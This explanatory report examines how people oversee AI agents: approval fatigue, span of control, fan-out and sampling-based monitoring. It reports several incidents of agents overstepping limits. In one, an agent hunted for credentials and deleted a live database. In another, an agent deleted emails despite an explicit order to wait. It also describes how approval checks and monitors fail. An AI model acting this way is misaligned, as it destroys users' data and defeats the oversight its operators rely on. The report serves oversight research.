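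Reviewing also becomes harder as agents write more of the code. Developers felt distant from code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. A developer can therefore become more familiar with the agent but less familiar with the product. One participant resisted this by reading and approving every line, because colleagues in meetings relied on him to know exactly how the code worked.

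These were heavy users with generous budgets who gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other people to find oversight harder.

### How familiarity can dull attention

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her point that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most. Suppose the invoice agent handles 95 invoices in 100 correctly. The bookkeeper used to process all 100 and got plenty of practice on the easy ones, but now handles only the five hardest without that practice.

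Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents can make people complacent, and research on automation has found the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues add that people tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). Operators who only watch also lose situation awareness, which makes it harder for them to take over.

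As the bookkeeper learns over several months what is normal, they also learn that checking is usually a waste of time, so familiarity makes them complacent as well as knowledgeable. A stranger hasn't become complacent but doesn't know what is normal either.

Approval prompts make the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

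A high acceptance rate is not by itself a sign of carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. It is more telling that much the same people, using the same product, rejected 3% of single commands but 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Operators usually have a view on what a plan proposes, whereas a single command may be a line of code whose consequences depend on details they cannot see. This agrees with the interviews, in which developers reported using what they knew about the agent mainly when planning.

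Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company had an interest in people scoring low, because it published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where deleting a file would have done them no harm. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

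Fatigue also explains less of the failure than the name suggests. Five testers in six missed the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired. They may never have read the prompts, or may not have expected to be responsible for them. None of them knew the project, so the experiment doesn't show whether its operators would do better. Someone who had run the same database for two years might recognise its name in a deletion command if they were still reading the prompts.

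### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than approval fatigue. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work of overseeing agents damages the abilities it depends on.

1. To catch an agent's mistakes, a person needs knowledge of the work, critical judgement and awareness of what the agent is doing.
2. People keep these abilities by using them. Handing work to an agent leaves fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or practise the task.
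3. The overseer therefore gets worse at judging the agent's work and relies more on signs such as a fluent explanation.
4. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans.
5. Such outputs invite even less scrutiny, and the cycle repeats.

The second and third steps have the most support, though much of it comes from other uses of AI. One study the paper cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which differs from supervising an agent. Other evidence is developers' own reports that they struggle to stay engaged. The interviews with 17 developers also support these steps, but Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not independent. The training loop in the last two steps is a possibility the authors infer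 from how companies use feedback. They do not show it happening to a deployed agent.

Even if the argument is right about skill, it only partly applies to familiarity. A bookkeeper might become slower at entering invoices by hand and still get better at predicting which ones the agent will mishandle. Whether they catch more errors overall would depend on which change was larger. Familiarity may be enough to catch a known kind of mistake, such as the combined file, but catching a new kind requires the accounting skill that has been fading.

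One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that users will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also say agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The second reply is stronger, because the workers who played the game with Marvin adapted to its errors but had to start again when an update brought new ones.

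Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors agree that these would help, but point out that a person still needs judgement to use an explanation, and that a wrong one can mislead. Better software also doesn't help someone who is exhausted or unsuited to the job.

The most ambitious objection is that developers will align AI systems so well with human wishes that oversight becomes unnecessary. The paper argues that this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks already require oversight. It adds that training on human preferences cannot be the whole solution if the people giving feedback have become worse at judging.

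Their proposed remedies include having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and moving people between tasks. Rotation might keep overseers alert, but it would leave them somewhat less familiar with each agent. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. For the bookkeeper, this could mean two altered invoices a month, with the result revealed before any money moved. Giving such invoices to both operators and strangers would also directly measure how much familiarity helps. However, such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the scores against the people it was meant to help.

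### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its credentials did not work, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. In about nine seconds, this erased the live database and the backups kept with it.

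Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups and added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

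No operator could have stopped the deletion in nine seconds, however well they knew the agent, and nobody needed to know the agent to notice the deletion afterwards. If knowing the agent could have helped, it would have been earlier, when somebody decided what the agent could access. In his post, copied on Readwise, Crane wrote that his company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete live data. Months of watching the agent might never have taught the company this about Railway's permissions.

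It would also have helped to know that a blocked agent may go looking for other credentials. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching files for other access tokens. A company with many agents can learn such things much faster than one person can. Suppose an invoice agent did something like this once in 10,000 sessions. The bookkeeper, at 100 sessions a week, would wait about two years on average to see it, and would have a 77% chance of not seeing it in the first six months. Across the company's 1,000 agents, it would happen about ten times a week, though someone would have to be looking to notice. A person who works with one agent will learn its frequent mistakes but can easily miss the rare ones, which may do the most damage.

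### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) instead describes an attempt to delete them. The reports all rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots, which are good first-hand evidence of the main events, but the exact damage is less certain.

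Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had gained her trust. She then connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger. By her account, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can continue. Her experience with the test inbox misled her about how the agent would handle the real one, possibly because the smaller inbox never produced a session long enough to need compaction.

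A more recent case shows that a short run of successes proves little. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports a developer's account of giving Claude Code 11 similar restoration tasks. The first ten went well. In the last, the agent was clearing a test folder that contained 614 links to his working files. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. An agent that fails one such task in ten will still complete ten in a row about a third of the time.

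Once the deletions began, though, Yue's knowledge of what she had told the agent was useful, because she could see at once that it was doing something she had forbidden. A stranger watching the same commands might have taken them for an ordinary clean-up. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent what is going on while it continues to issue commands, including one to discard everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Her messages did not stop it, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it and shut it down there.

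## How many agents one person can supervise

Summer Yue had only one agent to watch when it began deleting her email. An organisation with a fleet has to decide how many agents each person will supervise. This number is called the span of control, and researchers have studied it both for managers of people and for operators of robots and drones. Much of this research applies to AI agents, but it mostly measures how much work a supervisor can keep in progress and rarely how many mistakes the supervisor would notice.

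### Counting relationships

The management consultant V. A. Graicunas made the best-known argument for a small span of control in 1933 and again in *Relationship in Organization* (1937). He pointed out that supervisors have to deal with the relationships among their subordinates as well as with each subordinate. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has six relationships to deal with. Two are his one-to-one relationships with Dick and with Harry. Two are group relationships, because Dick behaves differently when Harry is present, and Harry when Dick is. The other two are cross relationships, what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which Tom must bear in mind when they work together without him.

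With n subordinates, there are n one-to-one relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships. Each subordinate can also appear in front of the supervisor with any combination of the others, which gives n(2ⁿ/2 − 1) group relationships. The total is

n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1).

| Subordinates | One-to-one | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
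| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

By Graicunas's count, adding a fifth subordinate raises the number of relationships a supervisor has to manage by 127%. He concluded that, outside routine work, nobody should supervise more than five people, and probably only four.

No measurement supports that limit. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can keep track of at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates, so he assumed the limit he was trying to derive. His evidence for a limit on attention was that most people can repeat back only about six digits. The totals also depend on how one counts. If each pair and each group counts once, five subordinates produce 41 relationships and six produce 78. Both this count and his include every possible relationship, even those that never matter to the work.

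Many managers have far more than five subordinates. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the average American manager has 12, and that a new engineering division at Meta has 50 employees per manager. Managers with 50 subordinates may well be overstretched, and Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 75% of heads of human resources thought managers were already overwhelmed. But Graicunas's formula, which gives a manager with 50 subordinates about 28 quadrillion relationships to deal with, doesn't help us decide whether 50 is too many.

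Graicunas's exception for routine work is more useful for AI agents. He accepted one person supervising more subordinates where their work does not overlap. A British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. A head office with widely scattered branches is similar.

The invoice agents fit this description as long as each one deals only with its own branch's suppliers. A person supervising 12 of them then has 12 relationships to think about instead of 24,708. But if the agents share a list of suppliers, one agent can save the wrong bank details and the other 11 can pay into that account. The supervisor then has to know which agents rely on which others, and 12 agents have 132 possible one-way links. So a change in the software that connects the agents can make the same number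 of them much harder to supervise.

### Supervisors at airports

*Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, a 2001 paper by the management researcher Jody Hoffer Gittell, compared the number of airport staff under each supervisor with how well flight departures went. According to Brandeis University's *Relational coordination playbook*, her research followed Southwest, American, Continental and United departures at nine sites over 12 months. Each departure involved 12 groups of workers, from pilots and mechanics to caterers and cabin cleaners. She measured how well these groups coordinated and the quality and efficiency of departures.

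Gittell reports in *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership* that quality was better, planes turned round faster and employees were more productive where airlines had more supervisors per worker. She had expected well-coordinated airlines to need fewer supervisors.

American Airlines had 33.8 front-line airport workers per supervisor, and Southwest Airlines had 8.7. American's supervisors had little time to observe or coach anyone, so they relied on performance figures. When a plane left late, they worked out which group to blame. One supervisor said they had time only for "the bad apples". Southwest's supervisors handled baggage alongside their staff and tried to find out why a delay had happened. A Southwest station manager said, "if we're screaming, we won't know why it was late."

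Much of the benefit of having fewer workers per supervisor came from people coaching people, and would not carry over to agents. Gittell found that smaller groups performed better because the workers coordinated better. They shared goals and respected supervisors who worked beside them. An invoice agent will not work harder if its supervisor also enters invoices.

But with 34 people each, American's supervisors also had few chances to see the work and judged it by its results. A company that replaces operators with a dashboard puts its overseers in much the same position. Gittell adds that narrow spans are especially valuable where the work gives people little useful feedback. Processing invoices is one example, because a payment to the wrong account may cause no complaint for weeks.

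The study covered only nine sites, and American and Southwest differed in much more than their spans. American had cut supervisors as part of a drive to become leaner, so its wide span came with a particular style of management. The study gives good reason to doubt that supervisors are mere overhead, but it doesn't identify a best span, even for airports.

### Fan-out

Supervision takes time, which is easier to count than relationships. RAND's *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"* treated workers as people waiting in line and their supervisor as the person serving them. If too many workers need help at once, some have to wait. Robotics researchers took a similar approach to supervising machines.

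Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with how a robot's performance declines after a person stops paying attention to it. Neglect time is how long the robot can run before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working acceptably, and it follows from these two times:

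1. Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's time. A full cycle takes 24 minutes.
2. The person spends 4 of those 24 minutes on the agent, which is one-sixth of their time. In general, this share is interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time).
3. If each agent takes one-sixth of the person's time, the person can handle six. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the share, or

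fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6.

The "plus one" is the agent the person is helping while the other five run alone. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the same idea to study whether robots leave their operator enough free time to manage a team of them. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gives two extreme cases. A car needs its driver's attention almost constantly, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person could look after a great many.

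The formula assumes the agents are alike, work independently and never need help at the same moment. It also assumes the person is busy every minute of the day. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the person in the example could handle about four agents instead of six. An experiment and a simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest that people working below full capacity may supervise robots more effectively.

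### The time it takes to remember

Giving an instruction takes up only a little of the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich list four things a person has to do: choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do next, and give it the instruction. They think the effort of understanding each robot's situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable robots become.

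Suppose the person in the example needs 4 minutes to recall what an agent was doing before the 4 minutes of help. Interaction then takes 8 minutes, and fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5. A company running 1,000 such agents at once would need 286 people instead of 167.

Familiarity shortens this recall. A bookkeeper who knows that an agent has trouble with combined files can look there first, while someone new to the agent has to read back through the session. But the more agents a person has, the less well they get to know each one. Suppose, as a guess, that recall takes no time with one agent and a minute longer for every agent added. With six agents, the person would need 5 minutes of recall before each 4 minutes of help, and could keep only about three of them going. Under this assumption, the person could keep up with just under four agents, with about 3 minutes of recall each time one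 needs help.

A company might find that its best operators can each manage six agents they know well, and then assign six to every operator. Operators given unfamiliar agents would lack the knowledge that made six possible. Even the original operators would gradually lose it if the company kept reassigning their agents or adding new ones.

How fast recall grows in practice is uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long people took to reorient themselves after switching between drones, but could not separate that time from the rest of the interaction. Their software recorded when someone selected a drone but not when that person understood its situation.

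With copies of one model, recall may grow more slowly than in the example, because the copies share many habits. Olsen and Goodrich note that a mix of robots is harder to manage, since the operator also has to adjust to what each one can do. They suggest that software should display what the operator would otherwise have to remember. For an invoice agent, this could be a short list of its recent payments and unresolved questions. They warn that software which chooses the next robot may lengthen recall, because the operator doesn't know why that robot needs attention.

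Familiarity also helps people judge how long they can leave an agent alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work unaided from the time a person thinks it can. The two most common fan-out models combine the two times, and in the study both predicted that people could manage more robots than they did. The less accurate a person's estimate, the further fan-out falls below what the robot would allow.

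The same example shows what happens when the estimate is wrong. If each agent can run for 20 minutes but the supervisor checks it every 10, the supervisor has time for only 3.5 agents. A supervisor who leaves each agent for 40 minutes seems able to handle 11, but at any moment about five of them have run too long for their work to be acceptable. The supervisor may believe they have nearly doubled their span, though only about six agents are still doing acceptable work, the same number as with checks every 20 minutes.

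### Experiments with drones

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include waiting. A drone may have to wait because its operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add both kinds of waiting to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the agent in the example waits 2 minutes for its 8 minutes of interaction to begin, fan-out falls from 3.5 to 3. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to interaction time, although it uses up the agent's time and not the person's, because they say the person should already have been helping during those minutes. They intend the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones someone can control.

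To test the formula, the researchers asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones attacking a series of targets. Nine participants had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with drones. After up to two hours of training, each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. They also compared four versions of the planning software. The simplest displayed a table of times, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

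The drones waited mainly because nobody had noticed a problem:

| Reason for waiting | Average time | 
|---|---|
| The operator was working out a solution and sending it | 82 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 seconds |

Problems that operators hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it. When the researchers included waiting in their prediction, the number of drones per person in the busier session fell by 36% with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% with the others.

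When software recommended changes to the schedule, its users spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A dashboard for AI agents could have the same effect if overseers spend their time clearing its suggestions instead of looking at the agents' work.

Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The operators also had at most a couple of hours' experience with their drones, so the experiment doesn't show how much better they would do after six months. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was doing nothing else, so they may have missed cases where someone was too busy with one drone to see that another was in trouble.

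Estimates of how many agents one person can supervise vary widely between tasks. Cummings and Mitchell report earlier simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 drones, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues reviewed this literature in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2013) and found that each additional vehicle appears to add less to the mission, until adding another reduces what the group achieves.

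People can manage more machines by commanding them in groups. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found in three experiments that this has a measurable drawback, because operators are less able to see and direct any one machine. The same would happen at the large company if it gave all 1,000 invoice agents a single set of standing instructions. One person could then change the rule for late payments everywhere in a minute, but would not know which branch had a good reason to pay a supplier early.

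### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies already operate with far more vehicles per person than these experiments suggest one person can supervise. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, or one person for about 43 vehicles. The ratio for cars on the road was probably lower, since some of the fleet would have been charging or under repair.

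Futurism quotes Waymo as saying that these staff "respond to specific requests for information" from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not watch every car. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty. Someone watching all 34 would have less than two minutes for each.

Staff at Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, have a similar role. In the Office of Senator Markey's *Company responses to RAO letter*, Aurora says they can offer information or advice but cannot drive a truck remotely. Its software follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Markey, a US senator, wrote to Aurora, Waymo and five other companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office's *Remote assistance investigation report* argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when nobody is behind the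 wheel than when the vehicle has a human backup.

A company could run AI agents in this way, with a few people answering questions from many agents. This works when the software sends a request, and it uses people's time well because they handle only the cases the software has flagged as difficult. But the software sends no request when it makes a mistake with high confidence. Passengers or other road users may well notice such a mistake by a car, whereas a wrong payment by an invoice agent may go unnoticed.

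### People who run several AI agents

Some people who run several AI agents at once have described how many they can manage. These anecdotes come from enthusiasts and are better evidence of how the work feels than of how many errors people catch.

In a post looking ahead to 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that he could "barely manage 4 AI agents at once". They kept asking for clarification or permission, and a task might take 30 seconds or 30 minutes. He lost track of which agent was doing what, and threw away half the work because the agents had misunderstood him. He reported that very productive software engineers manage 10 to 15. They write a detailed specification for each task, wait for the agents to finish and then review the results. They also discard about half the work and start it again with better instructions.

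An engineer with 14 busy agents may therefore get usable work from only seven. Throwing away the rest shows that the engineer is catching some failures, but only a later check could show how many faults remain in the work they keep. An engineer who works in batches and sees only finished work can judge whether it is good, but has less chance to discover how an agent goes wrong.

Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents open in separate windows. Adomaitis says this works but makes it hard to see what each agent is doing or how one agent's decisions affect another. The employees at Anthropic, whose agents spent most of their time waiting for a person, may have started more sessions than they could keep going.

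Adomaitis argues that control has never required seeing everything, and he does not conclude that people should run fewer agents. An experienced project manager cannot follow every detail of a large project, but can often sense that something is going wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of skill "absorbed coping". Adomaitis wants software that helps people use this skill by giving them an overview of all the agents and an easy way to examine one closely. His model is strategy games, in which players direct many units without constantly controlling each one.

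Closer checking can also do harm. Adomaitis mentions an experiment in which a group of agents worked on a large software product for two weeks with little human involvement. The agents made progress only once they could leave small faults to fix later, instead of having to perfect every intermediate result before starting the next step.

The comparison with a project manager is reasonable, but it depends on the manager's experience. Experienced managers can sense that a project is in trouble because they have seen many others, and often because they know the people involved. Someone who has just taken on seven agents has no such background. Better software could show them what the agents are doing, but they would still have to learn which behaviour is unusual.

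### Busy agents and noticed errors

Fan-out is the number of machines a person can keep busy, including any that are busy making mistakes, such as an agent entering bills in the wrong account. Oversight depends on how many machines a person can run and still notice their errors.

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people more simulated robots than they could use and counting how many were active, meaning moving, on average. This was a fair measure in their simulation, where a moving robot was always getting closer to its target, but they acknowledge that progress is harder to judge with more intelligent robots. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that rapidly approaches its target while heading into a dead end. It seems to be doing well until it has to turn back.

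Watching for mistakes can even lower fan-out. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by letting robots run until they stopped making progress. People controlling the robots left them alone for less time than that, partly because they saw dead ends ahead and changed the robots' course early. Intervening early was good oversight, but it reduced the number of robots each person could handle.

Careless supervision, by contrast, raises fan-out. If the person in the example approves the agent's work without reading it, interaction might take 1 minute instead of 4. Fan-out would then rise from 6 to 21, although the person would notice almost nothing in the work.

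Neglect time is also hard to define for an agent that handles invoices. Olsen and Goodrich's robots perform worse the longer a person ignores them, so someone eventually has to step in. An invoice agent may process 99 invoices correctly and then pay a fraudster, however recently someone checked it. If an agent never stops and its average performance never drops, its neglect time has no limit, and neither does its fan-out. By this measure, one person could supervise all 1,000 agents without looking at any of them. Making that person formally responsible for all the agents would not help the person notice errors.

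When one person supervises more agents, the number of missed errors can grow faster than the amount of work done. Suppose each agent makes five errors a week. A person with one agent catches four of them and misses one. With six agents there are 30 errors, and if the person now catches only half, they miss 15. The agents do six times as much work, but 15 times as many errors get through. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. A company that measured only how busy its agents were would see the sixfold gain but have no record of the extra errors.

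Cummings and Mitchell's version of fan-out partly meets this objection, because it gives a lower number when problems go unnoticed. They could measure unnoticed problems because their software recorded every problem the drones had. A company has no such record of its agents' errors, so it would have to plant errors or pay for a second, independent check to measure how many its staff miss. Without that measurement, it can estimate how many agents its staff can keep running, but not how many they can oversee.

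Fan-out is still useful as a rough upper limit for operators, who direct their agents as well as check them. Someone who cannot keep seven agents going is unlikely to have time to check the work of seven for subtle mistakes. Based on the evidence from drones and the accounts of people who run AI agents, a company that wants its operators to notice such mistakes should probably give each of them fewer than ten agents, and fewer still when the agents are unfamiliar. A ratio like Waymo's is more plausible where agents reliably ask for help, or where other people will quickly notice an error.

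The limit does not apply to overseers who only watch. Because they don't have to keep the agents working, they can oversee any number, provided they choose which ones to look at. Foster therefore describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing ordinary software is a matter of giving commands.

Olsen and Goodrich compare several ways of choosing what to watch, using the example of a security guard with many cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, all of them get equal time, but a fast intruder may pass one camera while the guard is watching another. The guard could choose from a display of every camera, but searching it takes longer as cameras are added. Software could instead pick out the cameras that detect the most movement, but on a windy night those could be the ones facing trees.

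## Reviewing a sample of the work

In sampling-based monitoring, an overseer reads a selected part of the agents' work and judges the rest by it. Factory inspectors have used the underlying arithmetic for about a century. Sampling works better in large organisations for some kinds of failure and in small ones for others.

### What a sample can find

Suppose a share p of all sessions contain a failure, and a reviewer picks n sessions at random and reads them. Any one session is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

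1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one session in 100 contains a failure, a reviewer who reads 10 sessions has about a 10% chance of finding one. Reading 100 raises the chance to 63%, and reading 300 raises it to 95%. These chances hardly depend on the size of the fleet, as long as the sample is a small part of all its sessions. A reviewer learns about as much from 300 sessions when the fleet runs 100,000 a week as when it runs 10,000, so the share of sessions that must be read falls as the fleet grows.

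By the rule of three, a reviewer who checks n pieces of the fleet's work and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p at which n reviews would all be clean 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For the invoice company, 1,000 clean reviews put the failure rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to 300 bad sessions among the 100,000 run each week. These could be scattered across the fleet or all come from three agents that get every invoice wrong. To bring the limit down to one session in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 sessions without finding a failure, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per session.

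Both formulas assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, 1,000 clean reviews put the failure rate below 0.6% instead of 0.3%. A stranger would not recognise some failures, such as paying the small local supplier on the due date, however many sessions they read.

### Shared faults and local faults

Suppose the invoice company reads a random 1% of its weekly sessions, or 1,000 out of 100,000, while a bookkeeper with one agent reads 10 of that agent's 100 sessions.

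Suppose also that every agent fails once in 1,000 sessions, perhaps because the shared model misreads a rare date format. The fleet then produces about 100 bad sessions a week. The company, which reads 1,000 sessions, has a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The bookkeeper, who reads 10, has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰). Reading all 100 of the bookkeeper's sessions would raise that only to about 10%, because in most weeks the bookkeeper's agent doesn't make the mistake.

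Now suppose the shared model is fine, but one agent gets 20 of its 100 invoices wrong because of a bad note in its memory. Each of those 20 sessions has a 1% chance of landing in the company's sample, so the company has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of catching at least one. If that agent's operator reads 10 of its sessions, the operator has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding a failure, because one session in five is bad.

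| Chance of finding a failure in one week | Every agent fails once in 1,000 sessions | One agent fails in 20 of its 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Company reading 1,000 of 100,000 sessions | 63% | 18% |
| Operator reading 10 of 100 sessions | 1% | 89% |

Overseers of a fleet are more likely to catch rare faults that all the agents share, but less likely to catch faults confined to one agent. If the bad note stays in place, the company needs about 11 weeks of sampling to have the same 89% chance of catching the fault that the operator has in one week. By then the agent has mishandled about 220 invoices.

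The operator's advantage in this example comes entirely from reading a tenth of the sessions instead of a hundredth. A stranger who read the same 10 sessions and recognised the fault would do equally well. The company could match the operator by reading a tenth of its sessions, but that would mean reading 10,000 a week, which would take just over eight full-time reviewers. A thousand operators reading 10 sessions each would do the same amount of work, but each would spend only 20 minutes on it, which is why small firms seldom notice the time it takes.

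Those thousand operators would have trouble recognising the shared fault, though. Together they would see about 10 failures a week, but most likely 10 different people would see one each, and each might take it for a fluke unless someone pooled the reports. A company that finds one misread date can search all its other sessions for the same mistake, which may be the greatest advantage a fleet has over separate operators.

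The company has the opposite problem with local faults. If its sample includes one of the 20 bad sessions, the reviewer sees a single wrong invoice among 1,000 and cannot tell whether the agent makes this mistake constantly or once a year. The sample has less than a 2% chance of including two or more. An operator reading 10 sessions has a 62% chance of seeing at least two, which is enough to suspect that something has changed.

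In these examples the shared fault spoils 100 sessions a week and the local one spoils 20, so a company that counts only wrong payments might accept the trade-off. The branch with the faulty agent would probably object, because a fifth of its suppliers' invoices are being processed wrongly.

### Choosing which sessions to read

Random selection gives every session the same chance of review, so the results represent the whole fleet. It also prevents anyone who wants a good result from influencing which sessions are read. But it covers agents unevenly. If reviewers pick 1,000 sessions at random each week from a fleet of 1,000 agents, about 37% of the agents will have no session read that week.

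Stratified selection divides the sessions into groups and takes some from each. If the company reads one session from every agent each week, its weekly chance of catching the local fault rises only from 18% to 20%. It could instead read 10 sessions from each of 100 agents and move to another 100 agents the following week. Under both plans, reviewers read 10 sessions from every agent in ten weeks and have an 89% chance of encountering the fault in that time. They tend to find it a little sooner by reading one session per agent each week. But they are more likely to notice a pattern by reading 10 at once, because they see one agent over many sessions, somewhat as its operator does.

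Risk-based selection concentrates on sessions where failures are more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 5,000 of the week's sessions involve new suppliers or changed bank details, and these contain 60 of the fleet's 100 failures. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them can expect to find 12 failures, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. The other 40 failures are in the 95,000 sessions that nobody reads. The rate of 12 in 1,000 is also a poor estimate of the fleet's overall failure rate, because it is twelve times the true figure.

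Organisations therefore often mix the two methods, but a small random sample gives weak assurance. If the company sets aside 200 of its 1,000 reviews for random picks and finds no failures in them, the failure rate among the remaining sessions could still be as high as 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.15% would take ten weeks with the same result, and the agents would have to stay unchanged throughout.

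The bookkeeper who opens every combined file and skims the rest is also selecting by risk, based on months of experience with one agent. If a company has no operators left to supply its list of risks, it will draw the list from past incidents.

Users' reactions can add to that list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to study how people respond to an AI system. Those responses help it detect and diagnose failures, including ones nobody had thought to test for. In the invoice fleet, a supplier's complaint or a reversed ledger entry could serve the same purpose. The method depends on somebody noticing the failure and responding to it, so it would miss a duplicate payment that the supplier doesn't report.

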